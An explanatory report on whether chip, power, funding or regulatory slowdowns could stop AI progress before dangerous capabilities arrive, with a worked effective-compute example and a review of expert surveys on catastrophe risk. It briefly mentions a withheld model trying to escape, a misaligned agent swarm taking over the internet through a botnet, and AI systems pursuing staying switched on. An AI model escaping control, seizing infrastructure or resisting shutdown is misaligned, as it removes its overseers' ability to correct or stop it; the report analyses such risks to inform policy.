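# Whether regulatory, hardware or funding slowdowns could halt AI progress before advanced systems become dangerous

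## What would have to slow down, and what counts as halting progress

Artificial intelligence has advanced quickly since about 2012, largely because developers have trained bigger models on more data with more computing power. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general ability of its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many researchers worry that frontier models will acquire a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of human control. Examples include helping with biological weapons, large-scale hacking and unsupervised AI research.

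A common view is that AI progress will stall before advanced systems become dangerous, because chips or electricity will run short, investors will lose patience, or governments will forbid the next step. This is plausible, partly because the boom began with resources that already existed, and such advantages eventually run out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) recounts that before ChatGPT appeared, the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text already existed in digital form.

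But people have predicted this slowdown before. In the early 2020s CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the computing power of a landmark model from 2012. That is growth of a little over 5-fold a year. CSET thought this rate was almost certain to end soon, because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large models were hard to spread across many processors. Yet the rate has barely changed. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts growth since 2020 at 5-fold a year. The failure of one forecast doesn't prove that the next will also fail.

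### The inputs and the brakes

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified account of how developers make a model. They build a large computer and use it for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. They then draw out particular skills through prompting, further training or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This takes chips, electricity, money, researchers, data and algorithms (the methods that turn the rest into a working model).

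Compute means either computing work, measured in operations (FLOP), or the chips that do the work, measured in operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Experiment compute is the computing power a developer spends on testing research ideas rather than on training a final model. A chip shortage limits both.

A funding slowdown would affect almost every input to AI progress, since money buys the chips, the researchers and much of the data. It would not by itself stop training compute from growing. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises 49% a year, which together give the roughly 5-fold annual growth in training compute. If budgets stayed flat while chips kept improving at that pace, developers could still train with about one and a half times as much compute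 each year. Shrinking budgets would slow growth more, but developers could keep using the chips they already had.

Hardware slowdowns are narrower, because a shortage of chips or power limits new compute but doesn't affect installed chips, data or known methods. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed from roughly 6-fold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. The largest AI data centres now need nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and centres of that size take around two years to build. A developer short of power therefore can't fix the problem quickly. A fall in new orders also takes time to have an effect, because projects near completion can still open.

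Regulation can restrict any input to AI progress. The most discussed form is a compute cap, a legal limit on the operations a developer may use or the chips it may own. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Governments could also restrict methods. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Governments could also make companies use, say, 70% of their compute to serve customers.

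Apart from limits on research itself, none of these slowdowns acts directly on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. Better methods that have already been found remain usable during a chip shortage. Algorithmic progress is fast, but its rate is poorly known. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a plausible range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

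### Which kind of stopping

Companies could stop developing stronger models tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's, though Rodriguez observes that many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT. AI Futures Project describes a simple version, a temporary pause in which developers must spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. Frontier training would stop, but people would still find ways to run the old models more cheaply. This kind of halt would protect only against capabilities that don't exist yet, because existing models could still do whatever harm they can do now.

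Rules that delay the release of a finished model don't count as slowing progress here. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends that developers keep building more capable models but test each one thoroughly before wide release, much as drug companies must. That could well reduce misuse by the public, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. The model would also remain inside the company, where hackers could steal it or, if it is capable enough, it could try to escape.

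Three outcomes need separate names, since "slowing AI" covers all of them.

- **Delay:** a milestone moves later once. In late 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while its products kept shipping, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes.
- **Slowdown:** the rate of progress falls for as long as the cause lasts. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. That wait recurs with every such model, so it is a slowdown, if a slight one.
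- **Halt:** the rate falls to zero.

A pause stops progress temporarily, so its lasting effect is a delay. The delay can be shorter than the pause because of compute overhang, which is computing power that accumulates unused during the pause and lets developers catch up quickly afterwards.

Most current industry proposals don't aim to halt AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legal speed limits but called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable.

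### Strong enough, and soon enough

A slowdown will stop AI from becoming dangerous only if it takes effect before the dangerous capability exists and is strong enough to keep progress short of it. A severe chip shortage in 2032 would come too late if the capability arrived in 2029. A funding crash next month might come early enough, but it would not be sufficient if it only delayed the capability from 2029 to 2030.

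The claim that a slowdown would give developers useful time is easier to defend than the stronger claim that it would halt progress before AI becomes dangerous. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. That may be right, but it depends on somebody using the time, whereas the stronger claim is attractive because, if it were true, nobody would have to do anything.

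The timing condition is hard to meet because slowdowns take time to have an effect. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that timescale is even roughly right, a fall in orders for data centres that take two years to build would take effect too late.

### A worked example

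Researchers combine hardware and algorithms into one measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer's training compute quadruples and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, an influential forecast from the early 2020s, turned this into a date. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra estimated how much compute human-level AI would need, estimated how fast effective compute was growing, and divided the distance by the speed. Growth multiplies from year to year, so the division uses logarithms:

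years to reach the level = log(distance) ÷ [log(yearly hardware growth) + log(yearly algorithmic growth)]

Suppose, for illustration, that hardware input grows 4-fold a year, algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and AI systems become dangerous at 1,000 times today's effective compute.

| Illustrative case | Hardware, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to the dangerous level |
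|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 4× | 3× | 12× | 2.8 |
| Hardware growth cut to 2-fold | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 |
| Hardware frozen, algorithms unaffected | 1× | 3× | 3× | 6.3 |
| Hardware frozen, exponential rate of algorithmic progress halved | 1× | 1.73× | 1.73× | 12.6 |

(Halving the exponential rate means that a 3-fold gain takes two years instead of one, hence 1.73, the square root of 3.)

None of these cases halts progress. Cutting annual hardware growth from 4-fold to 2-fold delays the dangerous level by about 13 months. Freezing hardware delays it by three and a half years, or nearly ten if algorithms also slow. These figures assume that the slowdown starts today. If the freeze starts two years from now, effective compute will already have grown 144-fold. With algorithms unaffected, the dangerous level would then arrive 3.8 years from now instead of 6.3, which reduces the delay from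 three and a half years to about one.

The difference between 6.3 and 12.6 years depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate without new hardware, and so does most of the rest of the argument. They might not, because researchers need compute for experiments to find out which ideas work, and some methods are only useful in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose value grows with scale. If that pattern is general, freezing hardware would slow algorithmic progress too, perhaps by more than half.

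Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour, could counteract this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, with models that build and train their successors as a possible later stage. In the extreme, this could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without more hardware. A smaller speedup could also undo a hardware freeze. If automation doubled the exponential rate of algorithmic progress in the example, to 9-fold a year, the dangerous level would arrive in 3.1 years with hardware frozen, almost as soon as at full speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.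 Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that AI itself was helping. But Anthropic's chips for experiments were not frozen, so the estimate doesn't measure progress on frozen hardware.

The example is crude in other ways. Nobody knows the distance, and 1,000 is only a round number. The formula also assumes that an improvement in methods is worth the same factor at every scale, which Epoch AI considers an oversimplification. Cotra's approach was reasonable, but the forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks some twenty years too late. Epoch AI attributes over a decade of that possible error to one input, an underestimate of progress in algorithms and data.

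### What the evidence can show

Surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect, including about events nobody can measure yet, but experts can all be wrong in the same direction. Capability tests come closest to measuring the timing condition. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. These estimates are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for one Claude model had an error range from 5 to 66 hours, and that the tasks were tidier than most real work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no true scale, in which case the meaning of "half the rate of progress" depends on the measure chosen. Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions but can't establish that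 the assumptions are true. For instance, the model of delay by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion. Measurements of algorithmic gains come almost entirely from years when compute was growing fast, so they are weak evidence about what would happen in a freeze. Figures on supply and investment can reveal a shortage early, but not how much it reduces capability. The record of laws and pauses shows what governments and companies have been willing to do, though outsiders can't always check it. Tech Trenches points out, for example, that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original and new dates of its postponed training run.

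## What surveys of AI researchers say about catastrophe

The timing of a slowdown matters only if AI is on course to become dangerous. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so much of the evidence comes from asking AI researchers what they expect. Most of them think a catastrophe is unlikely, but they typically put the chance at 5% or 10%.

### The 2023 survey

The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. People still quote its figures widely, although they are now three years old.

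AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and found 18,459 working email addresses. It offered each person $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist someday, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they directly estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions of this second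 question and gave each person one at random.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

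The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

In the table, the question about extinction from losing control of AI drew higher numbers than the question about extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a change of wording can produce a gap as large as the one between 5% and 10%.

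Wording has an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being possible by 2047. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like much the same event, and their combined answer was 2116. Answers also depended on whether people had to name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away under the first method and 34 under the second. AI Impacts sensibly gives the two methods equal weight, but Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. The resulting range, 2040 to 2057, is too wide to help much in judging whether a slowdown would come before AI becomes dangerous.

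AI Impacts also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality. These ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be. The engineered-virus scenario involves the kind of dangerous capability that a slowdown would have to prevent.

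### Newer answers

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the risk figures. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. With all three versions of the extinction question pooled, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

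The median doubled, but the mean moved by only two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or higher. In 2023, between 41% and 51% already did so on the three extinction questions, so a fairly small number of researchers changing their minds could have produced the whole jump.

These answers are also two years old. Portfolio notes that staff of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. More recent surveys are much weaker. For example, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. In that poll, 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be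 extremely negative and 48.5% expected it to be good.

### Why 5% and 3% can both be true

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. The team, at University College London (UCL), surveyed AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. In an open question, the team asked what one thing most worried them about AI, then sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

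However, the UCL question produces a ranking of worries, whereas the ESPAI questions produce probabilities. A researcher who believes that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation, but is almost certain to fill the internet with lies, may name the lies as the main worry. In ESPAI itself, respondents were more concerned about false information than about anything else on the list, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

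The 3.4% figure also depends on how the team divided answers into categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, "Advanced AI" had 2.0%, and human disempowerment had 1.0%. The four total about 10%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a minority, but it's roughly level with malicious use, which tops the list.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" whose harms come from how people use it. Their other results fit this fairly well, with 87% of respondents thinking that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. But the 3% doesn't show that researchers consider extinction implausible, because respondents weren't asked how plausible it was. The ESPAI medians don't show that extinction is most AI researchers' main concern, and the UCL answers are good evidence that it isn't.

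### Do researchers know the arguments?

One explanation for low estimates is that many AI researchers have never studied the case for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 people, mostly academics who had published on machine learning, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.

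Respondents who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

Field's explanation may be partly right, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also ran a more direct experiment, in which each participant read one of four short passages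 chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions changed too little to distinguish the effect from chance. This doesn't refute Field's explanation, because participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 people reached that stage, but it does suggest that explaining the argument once won't make sceptics agree.

Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also read a summary of an argument for worrying by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a powerful AI gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents were evenly split on whether working on it today is more or less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many researchers seem to accept the argument without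 thinking it should change what they do.

In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since somebody who thinks the true risk is 2% can find a figure of 50% absurd and still want researchers to work on the risk.

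### Who answers

The most common objection to ESPAI is that 85% of the invited researchers did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried researchers are overall.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several replies to the concern that the sample overrepresents researchers worried about AI. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few could have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many strongly worried people the sample can contain. Respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the full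 sample.

That last check is the most convincing, because people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire to publicise it, but it doesn't settle the matter. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would stay at 5% even if the least worried people had been the ones to drop out or skip questions, but this covers only people who had started the survey. Nobody can do the same calculation for those who never opened the email, who outnumber the respondents by more than five to one. If nearly all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. The data can't rule this out, though there's no particular reason to believe it.

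AI Impacts checked for some kinds of response bias by comparing public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person it contacted, women 66% and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Answers varied little with citation count, which suggests that junior researchers do not drive the results. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59.0% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with over 10,000. The share fell with time spent in the field, but was still 48.0% among people with twenty years or more.

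The UCL survey has a bigger problem with non-response. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3%) ended up in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues use the first figure as the response rate, while AI Impacts uses the second, rounded to 4%. The 15% response rate for AI Impacts' own survey counts everyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is probably the fairer comparison. UCL did not pay participants, and its report describes no check on how non-respondents differed.

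Selection has a far larger effect when the audience is self-selected. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the ESPAI extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' 5% in 2023. Part of the gap comes from changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress, but most people who consider the risk imaginary wouldn't attend such an event. A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders produced a median of 25%. Those leaders know the arguments much better than most ESPAI respondents do, but they also chose their careers because they found the arguments persuasive. It's hard to say how much of the gap between 25% and 5% comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

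ESPAI mostly misses staff at the frontier companies, but interviews offer some evidence of their views. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10% and called that number absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they include too many safety team members to be representative.

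### Vague outcomes, odd numbers and interested funders

Critics also object that ESPAI's questions combine literal extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who gives 5% might be thinking almost entirely of disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts this criticism. It chose the broad wording to cover any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, and it says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total. It is therefore a misquotation to say that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. The distinction matters less for judging a slowdown, since either outcome would be reason enough to want one.

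A more technical criticism is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities as percentages. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely might write 5% because it's a small number. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages.

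AI Impacts replies that a person with a tiny number in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that so many respondents wrote 10% or more that they can't all have meant "practically never". It adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably encountered other rare risks, give similar or slightly higher answers. These are good points, and AI Impacts knows of only one case of the million-fold effect. But the reply shows only that respondents didn't write 5% by mistake, not that they had thought it through. If examples of lightning strikes can change an answer that much, at least some people had no settled number before being asked.

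The objection about funding is the weakest. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, focuses on existential risk, and that Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 round, also pays for much of the work on reducing that risk. AI Impacts replies that such funding has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder, and that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias. Outsiders can check the results themselves because the team registered its questions and analysis plan in advance and published the anonymous answers. The main remaining way to introduce bias is through the choice of questions. O'Donovan and colleagues do think the questions are slanted, because they are based on the assumption that researchers have special knowledge of the future.

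Even experts may be unable to forecast advanced AI and its effects. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that they disagree so widely that most of them must be far off. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fourteen months apart, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the shrinking forecasts reflect real learning or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The December 2024 forecast of 2042 was about 18 years away, within that range.

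AI Impacts argues that decisions about AI already depend on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of a few thousand informed people are better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a fair argument for a modest claim. The surveys can't show that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%, and a cost-benefit calculation that relies on the difference would be unwise. They are much better evidence against the idea that only outsiders and eccentrics fear AI. Across several years, question wordings and levels of seniority, around half or more of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance.

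### Forecasts under slow and fast progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), unlike ESPAI, shows whether researchers think slower progress would make a catastrophe less likely. Every few months, the Forecasting Research Institute asks new questions of the same panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Keeping one panel lets the institute track how individuals change their minds, and makes a shift in the results less likely to come from a change in who answered. The results still depend on who agreed to join.

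Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Panellists gave estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

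| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert thinks an AI catastrophe this century is about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of that total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

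The forecasts support the view that slowing AI would help, but they don't suggest that it would remove the danger. An AI that is only an assistant in 2030 can keep improving afterwards, and the experts still gave it a 2% chance of contributing to hundreds of millions of deaths by 2100. The fivefold difference also doesn't isolate the effect of a slowdown. Someone who imagines slow progress may also imagine that the technology turned out to be harder than expected, or that governments were more careful, and either could lower the risk in ways that a chip shortage wouldn't. When ESPAI respondents moved human-level AI thirteen years closer between 2022 and 2023, their extinction estimates hardly changed. Those estimates would probably have risen if the respondents believed that speed multiplies the risk by five. But they weren't comparing two speeds side by side, and people who do so may exaggerate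 the difference.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10% of the population.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, in a study published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless the world adopts more safeguards. The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. The experts also rated who would suffer and who should act. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that responsibility for a risk included both an obligation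 to lead the response and the skills and resources to do it.

LEAP used a still lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from a single AI-driven event. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, against 35% for the public. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough estimate of about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Rapid progress would probably bring the first disaster forward as well. But in the rapid scenario AI already matches the best humans in 2030, so on these numbers a disaster will probably not come early enough to trigger regulation in time.

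## What researchers and forecasters expect to slow AI progress

LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe was several times more likely if AI progresses quickly, but they took the speed of progress as given. Survey designers have mostly studied possible slowdowns indirectly, by asking when human-level AI will arrive, how much past progress depended on each input, and whether governments will step in. The answers suggest that most experts expect obstacles but not a halt. In recent years, experts have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress.

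### Dates that assume no disruption

AI Impacts' best-known forecast doesn't measure how likely a slowdown is. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but they told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who expected a war over Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, had to leave it out of the forecast. The 2047 date is therefore an estimate of how fast AI would progress without a major disruption, and isn't evidence that a disruption is unlikely.

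The condition is also vague, so it is unclear which slowdowns respondents left out. A worldwide ban on large training runs is clearly a major disruption, but a researcher might well treat a collapse in AI investment or a chip shortage as part of the field's ordinary ups and downs.

The question about when machines could do every occupation had no such condition, and its 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one conceivable reason for the gap. It can hardly be the main reason, because researchers would then have to expect disruptions to delay progress by about seventy years. Respondents to the occupation question also had to consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. The gap remained in December 2024, when the two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio.

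Sentinel, a forecasting team, estimated when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophes and no slowdown by governments or the industry itself. Its median estimate was 2039, with a range from 2028 to 2050. The forecast is useful for judging how soon a slowdown would have to come, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters expect one.

### Half the inputs

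AI Impacts asked one question directly about slowdowns, though it concerned the past. Respondents estimated how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had been available. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. The estimates were fairly even, though, and respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues see this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

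The ranking is less reliable than it looks because the computing question used a different kind of halving from the others. Respondents imagined that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the real price of computing fell 100-fold, for example, the imagined price fell 10-fold, and a developer with a fixed budget would have had a tenth as much computing rather than half as much. Computing may have ranked first partly because respondents imagined a larger cut to it than to the other factors.

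The wording also doesn't distinguish delays from slowdowns. If an input grows 5-fold a year, as training compute does, a developer who always has half as much is only about five months behind, while one whose input grows at half the exponential rate falls further behind every year. Someone who took "half as much funding" to mean half the amount each year could reasonably give a much lower answer than someone who took it to mean half the growth rate.

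Many respondents seem to have misunderstood the question. Far more than expected answered 0% (no progress lost) or 100% (all of it lost), and it's hard to see how half the funding could have produced no progress at all. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood, and they left the question out of their main results when they published the survey in a journal in 2025. The answers support only the modest conclusion that researchers don't think AI progress depends on any single input. If they're right, a shortage of one input would slow progress without stopping it.

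### The speed researchers want

Researchers could slow AI progress themselves by refusing to do certain work or by supporting strict laws, but a 2023 survey found no majority in favor of slower progress. AI Impacts asked 675 respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate (4.8% "much slower" and 29.9% "somewhat slower"), 26.9% chose the current speed, and about 38% chose a faster rate (22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster").

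Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. This removes the most common objection to slowing down, that a less careful rival would take the lead. Even so, only one in twenty wanted much slower progress. The answers are three years old, and people may have changed their minds as AI became more capable.

In the same survey, some respondents read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 people, 9% thought it "quite likely" that the argument was broadly correct, 20% "likely", 24% "about even chance", 24% "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely". Another group gave a median 20% chance of a dramatic speedup, such as a tenfold one, within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80% within thirty years. A third group put the chance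 of machines vastly better than humans at every profession at 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

These medians have hardly changed since 2016, even though the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved a lot. Most researchers don't expect an explosion, but about half think the argument for one has at least an even chance of being right. If it is right, a late slowdown would have to overcome an acceleration on top of the ordinary pace of progress. However, two of the three groups were asked about the years after machines can do every human task. AI could take over AI research well before then, and the survey provides little evidence about the period in between, when a slowdown would matter most.

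### Forecasts that leave room for obstacles

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when LEAP's forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. They made their forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and could account for possible setbacks. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median of 2047.

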